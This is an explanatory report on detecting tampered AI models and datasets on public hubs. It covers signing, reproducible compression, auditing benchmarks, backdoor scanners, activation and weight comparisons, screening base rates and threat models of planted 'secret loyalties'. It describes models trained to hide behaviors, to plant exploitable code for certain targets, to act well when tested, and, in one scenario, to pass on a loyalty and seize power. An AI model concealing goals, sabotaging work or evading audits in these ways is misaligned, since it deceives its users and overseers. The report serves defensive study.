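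Sigstore is a newer system that makes signing easier. As *Sentry* (2025) describes it, signers prove their identity by logging in to an existing account, and a public log records each signature. Owners can search the log for signatures they did not make. Sigstore now has a version for models, and Nvidia signs models in its own catalog.

Signing is uncommon even in ordinary software, where it has a much longer history. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.9 billion recorded changes to public code. Only 0.02% of the signed changes used the family of methods that includes Sigstore. These figures aren't specific to AI models, so they are at most a rough guide to how common signing is on hubs.

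### Signed originals and unsigned copies

The signed file often isn't the one people run. A developer may sign the original weights, while users download a compressed copy that someone else made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the person who compressed the model can sign the copy too, but that the signature is just as valid if they added a backdoor.

To show that a copy faithfully represents the original, someone else would have to repeat the compression and get the same file. Liu and Tsai write the process as

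Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the compressed file and T is the compression process. W is the original weights, θ the compression settings and C the calibration data, which indicates which parameters most need precision. M covers other parts such as the chat template, and E is the computing environment. The environment matters because the compression program searches for the best scale for each small group of parameters. Processors and compilers round numbers slightly differently, which can change the scale it chooses and therefore the file's hash.

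Of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, 198 contained a usable model file. None recorded enough information to repeat the compression exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the computing environment. By comparison, volunteers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and get identical files.

For four repositories, the published information alone did not reproduce any of the main compressed files, but the problem looks fixable. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave the same result on every system they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

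Even an exact match would prove only that someone had compressed the original honestly. If the original has a hidden disposition, the copy will probably have it too.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The version for AI can also list base models, datasets, software libraries and training settings. These lists are useful after someone has found a problem. If researchers discovered Alder's refund habit, a company with complete lists could search them for Alder instead of investigating every model it uses.

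*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studies AI bills of materials for Hugging Face models, using a generator from the security organization OWASP. The generator scores each one out of 100 for how much of the expected information it contains. A high score means the fields are filled in, and a false entry could count as much toward the score as a true one.

The maker of a bill of materials also has to know what to declare. If the university group had not named Alder as the teacher, an honest bill of materials for Birch-Service could leave Alder out, as could its model card. If the group had named Alder in a signed declaration, the signature would show who made the declaration and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether it was true.

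## Tests for hidden tendencies and what they cost

A signed, malware-free model can still have a hidden disposition, and finding it requires testing the model itself. The possible tests depend on the tester's access. Anyone who can send a model messages can question it. Someone with the weights can also study the model's internal activity or compare its weights with those of a trusted parent model. Someone with a suspect dataset, or access to the teacher model that wrote it, can train another model on the text and see what changes.

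A test's detection rate is the share of tampered models it finds, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models it flags. Researchers report detection rates far more often than false-alarm rates, although false alarms are the bigger problem on a hub with millions of models.

### Questioning a model

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The trial was small, involved a single model, and can't be repeated with people who already know the answer, so later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents.

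AuditBench is a set of 56 models for such agents to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues made them by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, with four versions for each behavior. The behaviors include subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team also trained the models not to disclose these behaviors when asked.

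The investigating agent, which runs on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the model being tested, changes that model's standing instructions and follows up on odd answers. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model judges whether any of them is right. The team ran this test 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

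With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, which gave the agent far more material than its own questions did. Some tools made the results worse. One altered the suspect model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often reported problems it did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

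These averages combine very different results. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. The groups differed only in how the researchers had trained the models to have the behaviors and not to disclose them, which a hub testing a model would not know.

Repeating a test doesn't necessarily help. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and 15 of 16 with a better tool. Results also depend on which situations a tool covers. When the agent received transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool with 106 default scenarios, it recognized models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it recognized models with strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

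Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark measures misses but not false alarms. The agent would submit ten guesses about a harmless model too, and someone would have to check them. If each guess took about 1,400 conversations, half with the suspect model and half with an ordinary one, as in the refund example, checking all ten would take about 14,000 conversations, which is practical for one important model but not for every upload.

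Questioning a model works best for tendencies that appear in ordinary use. It is unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger, and it can also miss models that deliberately underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which questioning alone was not enough to identify such models.

### Reading internal activity

A tester with the weights can look for signs of a backdoor without guessing what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this in three stages. First, the scanner gets the model to reproduce text memorized from training. Tampered models tend to memorize their backdoor training examples especially well, so this text often contains the trigger. The scanner then selects strings that stand out in the text. Finally, it scores each string by how the model reacts to it and returns a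 ranked list of possible triggers.

One sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the next. A tampered model attends to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Another sign is a sudden drop in the variety of possible answers, which the scanner measures by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If ten tokens are equally likely, H is about 3.3 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 99% and the other nine share the rest, H falls to about 0.1 bits.

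Microsoft tested the scanner described in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reports a harder test, with backdoors that produced insecure code, in which the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models.

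This is a good detection rate, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. Microsoft also made the tampered models for the test. The scanner only has to run the model, with no extra training, so it needs relatively little compute. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoors and should be only one part of a wider defense. It searches for triggers, so it could not find a constant tendency such as Alder's.

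#### Comparing activity with the parent model

Another method can reveal a constant tendency if the tester has the base model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of its base. The method runs both models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and, at each of the first five tokens, calculates the average difference:

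δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

Here h is the list of activations halfway through the model. The tester then either translates δ into the words it most resembles, or adds a larger multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations and reads the output.

The web text has nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the results often reveal the subject of the training data. One of the 33 test models was a Qwen model that had learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. Its training data never mentioned an animal, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten words that best matched δ. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as an agent that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

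The traces seem to come from training on data with a single theme, and they are much weaker when the data also includes unrelated material. An ordinary fine-tune on varied data might therefore show little. A harmless customer-service model would also show traces of customer service, so the method gives a clue about what a model learned but not about whether it is harmful. Traces that don't match the model card would be more informative. If the card described general customer service but the traces repeatedly pointed to one supplier, the tester would know to ask about that supplier.

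#### When the parent is missing

A tester who doesn't have the suspect model's base model can use another model that is probably clean. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary activity but not its hidden behavior. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for prompts where their activations differ most.

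The method ranks the wider set's 518 groups of ten prompts by disagreement. A ranking that put all the relevant groups first would score 1. With the plain distance between activations, scores ranged from 0.40 for a copy of the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* to 0.91 for a backdoor that disabled refusals. Random rankings scored about 0.17 and 0.31 for the same two models.

The method also ranked prompts about topics censored in China higher than chance would for Qwen2.5, in which nobody had planted anything for the experiment. The score depended on the measure of disagreement. It was 0.54 with plain distance and 0.30 with a measure that ignored the size of the activations, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

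The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the test backdoors because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts, but a real tester's collection might not. Some prompt will also always top the list, even for a harmless model, so a person must decide whether the top of the list means anything. Haselhorst and colleagues estimate that the method takes roughly one short fine-tuning run per model. They also checked their own backdoor for the memorization that Microsoft's scanner relies on and found only weak evidence of it, so memorization may not be a reliable sign of every backdoor.

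Finding what triggers a behavior is even harder when the trigger is a situation rather than a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor can be easier to catch while it is operating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading the activations of sleeper-agent models scored above 99% at telling inputs that were about to set off the backdoor from other inputs. Such a classifier would let a company stop an answer without knowing the trigger, although the score might be lower for other kinds of models or backdoors.

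### Comparing weights with a trusted parent

The largest effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. It began in 2019 and covered image recognition, language models and other systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

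The first was weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in the parameters without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the testers had similar models for comparison. It performed much worse on large, complex models because a backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out.

The second was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It required much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as models grew. For large language models, however, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, partly because there are so many possible inputs. Microsoft's scanner partly avoids this problem by searching only text that the model has memorized, so it covers fewer kinds of backdoors.

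TrojAI also found that models develop "natural" trojans without any tampering. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and someone could exploit that shortcut as they would a planted trigger. A detector that flags a natural trojan has found a real weakness but not an attack, so even a correct alarm may not be grounds for a hub to accuse the uploader.

If the parent model is available, a tester can subtract its weights from the suspect's. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) applied this to two tampered models and a harmless fine-tune, all with the same Llama base. The check looked for individual changes far larger than the others, or changes concentrated in a few directions. It flagged all three models, including the harmless one.

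The check gave almost the same results for the harmless model and one of the tampered models. Both had changes in 196 tables of parameters, which together made up 87.7% of the model. The largest change was 14.6 standard deviations from the average in the tampered model and 14.1 in the harmless one. One harmless model is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the result confirms that a large change in the weights is not a sign of tampering.

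Comparing weights still takes little compute, since it only requires reading two files and subtracting. It is better for deciding what to test than for judging whether a model is safe. If a supposedly new upload has the same weights as its parent, a tester can reuse the parent's results. If a publisher describes a small change but nearly every table of weights is different, the tester should ask why.

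### Training another model to see what changes

The owl experiment suggests a different test. If a teacher's hidden traits can pass to its students, a tester can train a student and study it instead of the teacher.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes STIFLE, a method for finding a trait that nobody has named in advance. One teacher model writes datasets for several unrelated tasks. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model, called a student, on each dataset and records how its parameters change. Skills should vary from task to task, but a trait of the teacher should affect every student in much the same way.

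Averaging the changes is not enough, because the skills are usually much stronger than the trait. STIFLE therefore also divides by how much each direction of change varies between students:

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures the variation. Suppose the trait has an average strength of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while a skill has an average strength of 5 and a variance of 4. Dividing by the variance gives the trait a value of 1 / 0.01 = 100 and the skill a value of 5 / 4 = 1.25, so the trait goes from one-fifth as strong as the skill to 80 times as strong.

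Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with teachers that preferred particular animals. The ten tasks ranged from lists of numbers to summaries of news stories, and each student trained on 10,000 examples. To test the method on one task, they calculated the trait's direction from the students of the other nine. Removing that direction from the remaining student got rid of the animal preference without harming its work. When they amplified the direction instead, the student mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a tester could discover the trait without knowing to ask about animals.

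The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues present it as a screening aid whose output a person must interpret. They report no detection or false-alarm rate for it. The method also assumes that the trait transfers consistently, which may not be true. In the news task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. They have not tested the method on backdoors.

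#### Students that reveal more than their teachers

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, had the simpler aim of finding out whether a student would learn about a teacher's hidden behavior without learning to hide it. They collected an AuditBench model's answers to ordinary chat questions, along with the probabilities of its 20 most likely next tokens. They trained the original Llama model on this data for 2,000 steps of 16 examples each. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what made it different from other AI assistants, and took four answers to each.

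Across 14 hidden behaviors, the teachers revealed their behavior in an average of 22% of answers on the most direct version of the test, compared with 65% for the students. Another AI model, which was not told what to look for, read three randomly chosen answers at a time. It identified at least the subject of the behavior in 38% of attempts with the teachers and 78% with the students.

The students' scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each student at many points in training and used its highest score. But they did the same with the student of a harmless teacher. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at most 1.5% of that student's answers seemed to reveal the behavior. For the other two, trying to form an emotional bond with users and self-promotion, the figure was 16.5%, compared with 100% and 97% for the students of the tampered teachers. The harmless teacher's student had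 sometimes given such answers before training. This is one of the better checks for false alarms in this research, although it covers only one harmless teacher.

The method worked even for behaviors that the training data rarely showed, and deleting the visible examples made no significant difference. But the student needed to share the teacher's base model. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same data, only 18% of its answers revealed the behavior, fewer than the teachers' own. The method also did much worse on the AuditBench models that were most resistant to disclosure, raising the average only from 0.3% to 7%. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the method works only if the teacher represents its hidden behavior in some accessible form, which a model with a backdoor may not do.

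### What theory says about detection

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect even with full access to the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount.

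Undetectable has a precise meaning here. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ the one with the backdoor. For every test D that runs in a practical amount of time,

|P(D flags h̃) − P(D flags h)| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter. A test could still flag 90% of the tampered models, but only by flagging about 90% of the honest ones too. Its alarms would carry no information.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. In one, they use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) from anyone who can only query the model. Without the signing key, finding even one input on which the tampered and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature. This result does not protect the backdoor from someone who examines the weights.

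The other result covers testers who have the weights and even the training data, but it applies only to particular types of simple network, not to the large language models on hubs. The attacker follows the normal training method on honest data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers the method uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some on which modern cryptography relies, are too hard to solve in practice.

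Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions. That is true in the sense that no practical test can detect every possible backdoor. A test may still find the backdoors attackers actually use, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its trial. The theorem has little bearing on a constant tendency such as Alder's, which shows in everyday conversations.

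Some defenses don't depend on detection. A customer could require proof that the company had carried out the training correctly with truly random numbers, but such proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. The customer could also add random noise to each input so that small changes no longer have an effect. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be, and too much noise makes the model useless. A little further training may not help, since the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

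Backdoors planted through poisoned data have a weakness that these cryptographic ones lack. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that because the model must learn from labeled examples which inputs count as triggers, a defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard to plant this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this argument, as the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction either rose together or both stayed at chance.

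This is more useful after an attack than before one, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. A company that had recorded an incident in its logs could use those logs to work out the rule and block new triggers. Kaneko also limits the result to reconstructing the rule, which is a different problem from detecting a backdoor.

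### Screening every model on a hub

Suppose a hub tests 3,273,389 models, the number Düzgün scanned in November 2026, and 100 of them are compromised. Suppose also that the test detects 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which would be better than anything researchers have demonstrated for hidden dispositions. It would find 90 of the compromised models and wrongly flag about 32,700 harmless ones, so only about one flagged model in 365 would be compromised.

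The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of models that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Because π is so small here, raising d from 90% to 100% would add only ten correct alarms. Lowering f matters far more. For half of the alarms to be correct, f would have to be about 0.003%, or one in 36,000. To be reasonably confident of such a low rate, researchers would need to test about 109,000 clean models without a single false alarm. Microsoft tested 13.

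Reviewing every false alarm at an hour each would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. A second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would narrow the list to 81 compromised models and about 330 harmless ones, so one alarm in five would be correct. But the two tests may well make the same mistakes. A harmless fine-tune on an unusual subject might have both unusual weights and unusual internal activity.

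The published results are not good enough to put real numbers into this calculation. The table shows one test for each kind of access.

| Test | Result on tampered models | Result on harmless models | Work for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning, Sheshadri and colleagues | Correct behavior named in 58.0% of runs with the best tool | None in the benchmark | One agent run of 25,000 tokens, plus the model's answers |
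| Internal activity, Microsoft | 36 of 41 found when the response was fixed | 0 of 13 flagged | Running the model, with no training |
| Weight comparison, Tanveer | 2 of 2 flagged | 1 of 1 flagged | Subtracting one file from another |
| Trial training, Prasanna and colleagues | Behavior revealed in 65% of students' answers on average | At most 1.5% of answers for 12 behaviors and 16.5% for two | One training run on 32,000 examples, plus 200 answers |

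The tests differ even more in the computation they require than in their error rates. As a rule of thumb, running a model with N parameters on T tokens takes about 2NT arithmetic operations, and training an adapter takes about 4NT. Comparing the internal activity of two 7-billion-parameter models on 50,000 tokens would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A chip that did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in under four seconds, not counting the time to load the models.

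Ten training runs like those in STIFLE would take the same chip about 70 minutes, if each example had 200 tokens. Comparing internal activity for every model on the hub would take one chip about four and a half months, while doing the training runs for every model would take over 400 years. These figures are rough because models on a hub vary greatly in size, but they suggest that a hub could run a simple internal test on every model and trial training on only a small selection.

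### What each defender could check

Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organization to fully vet the models and datasets it gets from others. The people along a chain like the one from Alder to the bicycle retailer have access to different things, so they can divide the work.

A hub is in the best position to run tests that need little compute on every upload. It could compare each chat template and set of weights with those of the declared parent, and look for traces of fine-tuning that don't match the model card. It could keep the results by file hash, so one test would cover every identical copy, and run the tests again when an owner replaces a popular file. With so many false alarms, it should treat a flag as a reason for further testing, not for removing the model. It should also avoid a badge labeled only "Safe".

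A dataset publisher may be the only one who knows which teacher wrote the data. The university group in the example could question Alder before generating 50,000 conversations with it. It could also have Alder write datasets for several other tasks and apply STIFLE, which might take about an hour of computing time for a model of Alder's presumed size. The most useful step would be to name the exact version of Alder on the dataset's page, which would take almost no effort and let developers tell whether their own model shared a base with the teacher.

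Model developers have the most material to test, because they hold the base model, the new data and the finished model. Before a long training run, a developer could train on a sample of the dataset and on a similar sample from another source, and compare the results. The second sample is important because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers. If the full dataset has 500,000 examples, each sample of 10,000 adds only about 2% to the training. A small adapter might work best for the trial, since it was the more sensitive option on small datasets in experiments by Feng and colleagues.

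A trial like this can still miss a tendency that appears only with more data, so the developer should also test the finished model by comparing its internal activity and answers with the base model's. Screening the text itself can also help, although it caught only some of the biased datasets in the experiments by Cho and colleagues.

A small company can rarely run any of these tests. The bicycle retailer has a compressed copy of a model, no training records and probably nobody who could interpret a list of activations. But unlike most other testers, it knows what the model will be used for. It could write several hundred realistic questions about refunds, repairs and warranties, ask both its chosen model and one from an unrelated developer, and look for consistent differences. It could also reuse the questions on every new version and watch for an unexplained drop in refund requests.

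These checks won't find a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the retailer can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. A chatbot that can look up an order but cannot issue payments, run programs or contact outside servers has little opportunity to cause serious harm, whatever it has learned. For more critical uses, Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated testing team or a certification body, which could test a widely used model once on behalf of thousands of small companies.

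### Which files to check first

Checking only widely used models avoids most of the false alarms. Longpre and colleagues identified 2,875 popular models that received about half of all downloads. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 29 of them, few enough for experts to examine each one closely.

Downloads alone are not the best guide, because a file can also affect people through its descendants. A rough measure of a file's reach is

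U + sV

where U is the number of products that use the file directly, V the number that use its derivatives and s the chance that a tendency survives in them. Suppose that one model is in 1,000 products and has no derivatives. Another is in only 200 products, but its derivatives are in 6,000. If s is 0.5, the second model has a reach of 3,200 and should come first. A tester could then adjust the order for how easily someone could have tampered with each file and how much the test would cost.

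By this measure, the first files to check would be the base models with the most descendants. The 271 Qwen base models account for more than 130,000 recorded derivatives. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about three of those base models. The next files to check would be fine-tunes from lesser-known publishers that many other models build on, such as the two behind most derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1. These fine-tunes may deserve more suspicion than the base models because people know less about who made them.

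When a publisher repackages a popular model and records the conversion settings, repeating the conversion may be easier than testing the file for hidden behavior.

Synthetic datasets are harder to rank without counts of their reuse. A hub could make a partial list from the dataset fields on model cards and its own download logs. Datasets should be near the top if their teacher model belongs to the same family as many of the models trained on them.

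A tester should also fine-tune each important base model on trusted data and test the result, because a backdoor like the ones Hu and colleagues planted may appear only after fine-tuning.

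## Expert assessments of attackers, reach and harm

How much effort such checks deserve depends on who would plant a tendency and how much harm it could do. There are too few confirmed cases to estimate either from experience, so researchers, legislators and security agencies have published reasoned judgments instead. Their conclusions depend heavily on their premises. Most of the more alarming assessments concern tampering inside a leading AI company rather than a stranger uploading a file to a hub.

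### What a secret loyalty is

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Joe Kwon and colleagues define a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. They call that actor the principal. The principal could be a government, a company or an executive at an AI developer.

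Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, distinguishes loyalties by how readily they become active and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. Suppose a maker of bicycle brakes had paid someone to tamper with Alder. If Alder did nothing more than recommend that company's brakes when a customer asked about brakes, the loyalty would be narrow in both respects. With a broad loyalty, Alder would look for ways to favor the company in every conversation. It might exaggerate a rival's safety problems while helping a shop with its stock order, and behave well whenever a conversation looked like a test. Alder's refund habit would be a secret loyalty only if someone had planted it for somebody's benefit.

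Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built narrow loyalties into Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, and auditors who could only exchange messages with the models rarely found the loyalties. Kwon and colleagues say it is still an open question whether anyone can build a broad loyalty with current methods.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider sophisticated loyalties the most severe long-term threat from tampering. They worry least about political bias, because testers can find a consistent slant by repeatedly asking a model about politics. But they analyze only the most advanced AI systems, which many people test. A slant in a small customer-service model could go unnoticed for much longer.

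### The case for catastrophic harm

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how a secret loyalty could lead to catastrophe. It is a rough research note by Tom Davidson, whose organization has studied how AI could help a small group seize power. Davidson imagines an AI company whose models match human experts at AI research and do nearly all of that work. One model has a secret loyalty and tampers with the development of its successors so that they share it. Eventually all of the company's most capable systems serve the same principal and seize power on the principal's behalf.

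This argument depends on how capable the first model is. In January 2026, Davidson thought that such attacks could be truly catastrophic only with AI much more capable than the models that existed then. A few months later, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, but might well gain them soon. AI has advanced quickly since then, so neither judgment offers much reassurance about today's strongest models.

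Severe harm might not require such a capable model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding agent in 2028 that adds exploitable bugs when it recognizes American software. Its developer discovers the backdoor nine months later, after banks, defense contractors and government agencies have deployed code they can no longer trust. The agent has no strategy of its own, but it does so much damage because, in this scenario, AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies and a handful of agents account for most of it. Even then, the attackers first have to break into the developer's systems.

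Forethought recommends three safeguards: preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, auditing the finished model, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Davidson suspects that leading companies reliably do only the second. If so, swapping in a tampered model would probably be easier than poisoning data. Davidson also expects the first two safeguards to be insufficient in the long run without the third. A developer who builds on a downloaded checkpoint can pin the version and audit it, but usually lacks a complete record of its training data and so has only the first two safeguards.

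The researchers who make this case know one another well. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, Lamerton writes that Forethought was looking for someone to do technical work on the subject and introduced Lamerton to Roger. Davidson then helped with their experiments, and Kwon and Davidson each thank Roger for comments on their own work. Lamerton adds that very few people work on the problem. The researchers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among several separate groups would be.

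### Motives for planting a tendency

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have large budgets, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging important technology, but they risk retaliation if caught. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee describe a different motive for China, that of making foreign companies depend on its models. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the country's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

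That motive gives China a reason to spread its models, but also a reason not to tamper with them, since customers would leave if someone found a backdoor. A government might still accept that risk to reach a valuable target. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organization than for a Chinese one. As with DeepSeek-R1, the behavior alone doesn't show whether anyone intended it. The chairmen also point to recent breaches at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Those breaches show how an open model can help a criminal who controls it, which is a separate danger from a hidden tendency.

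Banerjee and Aarne rank criminals low among potential attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. They consider one possible exception, biasing the models that financial firms use and trading ahead of the effect, but think it would be too unpredictable and too likely to attract regulators. The incidents on Hugging Face fit this view, since the thieves used ordinary malicious code or chat templates.

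However, planting a backdoor in a small open model takes less skill than attacking a leading company. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in such a model as a demonstration, using publicly available materials and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to disclose a project's credentials. Criminals on hubs already steal credentials, so they should probably rank higher as a threat to hubs than they do in Banerjee and Aarne's list.

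A company could profit from a model that quietly recommends its products. The model would need no trigger, and even a small slant might be very profitable across millions of conversations. The company would also be easy to suspect, because it would benefit from the slant. Executives at AI developers have better opportunities than most people to tamper with a model, because they can override security rules and pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for misconduct by powerful executives. The fraud is also a technical precedent, since Volkswagen's software recognized official tests and reduced emissions only during them.

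Activists might want a model to promote their cause. The closest group assessed in *AI Integrity* is terrorist organizations, which Banerjee and Aarne consider moderately likely to try an attack but less likely than states to succeed. They expect such groups to rely on crude poisoning of public data. Most activists have nothing to do with terrorism, but their money and skill are similarly limited. Still, Banerjee and Aarne report that one person, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, enabled users to bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 by putting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training.

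*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that people are unlikely to plant a whole ideology, partly because few extremists have access to a developer's training process. That reason doesn't apply to hubs, where anyone can upload a file. An extremist who uploaded one would instead have to get others to adopt it.

### From an upload to serious harm

Five things have to happen before a tampered file on a public hub can do serious harm. Developers must adopt the file, the tendency must transfer to their models, it must survive later training, it must escape testing, and the final system must have enough power to cause damage. The chance of harm from one upload is

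*a* × *t* × *s* × *e* × *h*

where the letters stand for the chances of these five steps in order, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

If a stranger's file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in an important system, and each of the four other steps has a 50% chance, the chance of harm is 1 in 16,000. If a well-known developer whose models are certain to be adopted released the same file, the chance would be 1 in 16. These numbers are invented, and the real chances would affect one another. For example, a stronger tendency is more likely to transfer and survive, but it is also easier to notice.

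#### Adoption

An uploader can't choose who uses a file. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning public training data as "spray and pray", because the attacker doesn't control whether a developer selects the data or what the model learns from it. An insider avoids much of this uncertainty. Most of the data companies use in later stages of training is private, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies may check it less carefully than internet text.

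This is a serious objection to the hub route for a spy who needs to reach one particular ministry, but it matters less for a thief who can use anyone's password.

#### Transfer and survival

A tampered checkpoint already has the tendency when someone downloads it, so transfer is mainly a question for datasets. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon distinguishes a favorable slant from the strategic pursuit of a goal. Draganov and colleagues trained a model on covertly pro-British data, and it then named the United Kingdom as its favorite country. A loyal model would also have to work out what served British interests in a new situation, weigh the risk of discovery and try to pass its loyalty on. Kwon calls the difference large and considers it an open question whether the same kind of data could produce this kind of loyalty.

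Kwon also expects a loyalty to need much more poisoned data than the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor. The model would have to learn who the principal is and how to pursue the principal's interests in situations that the training data didn't cover. This is plausible, but Kwon presents it as a hypothesis for experiments to test. Davidson's catastrophe requires a model that can generalize in this way, but stealing credentials or recommending a brand of brakes does not.

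The evidence on whether hidden behaviors survive further training mostly concerns backdoors with fixed responses, which lasted almost perfectly in some experiments and mostly disappeared in others. A broad loyalty might be harder to train away because it affects many situations, or easier because ordinary training data would contradict it more often. No one can measure which effect is stronger until someone builds a model with such a loyalty.

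#### Testing

Davidson wrote in January that tests using only conversation could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger reported in May that such tests mostly failed. This may be partly because Lamerton and Roger studied narrow loyalties, which testers have few chances to see, while Davidson was also thinking of models that pursue a hidden goal all the time. Lamerton and Roger could reliably identify the poisoned examples when they screened the training data, but a developer who downloads only the finished model can't do that.

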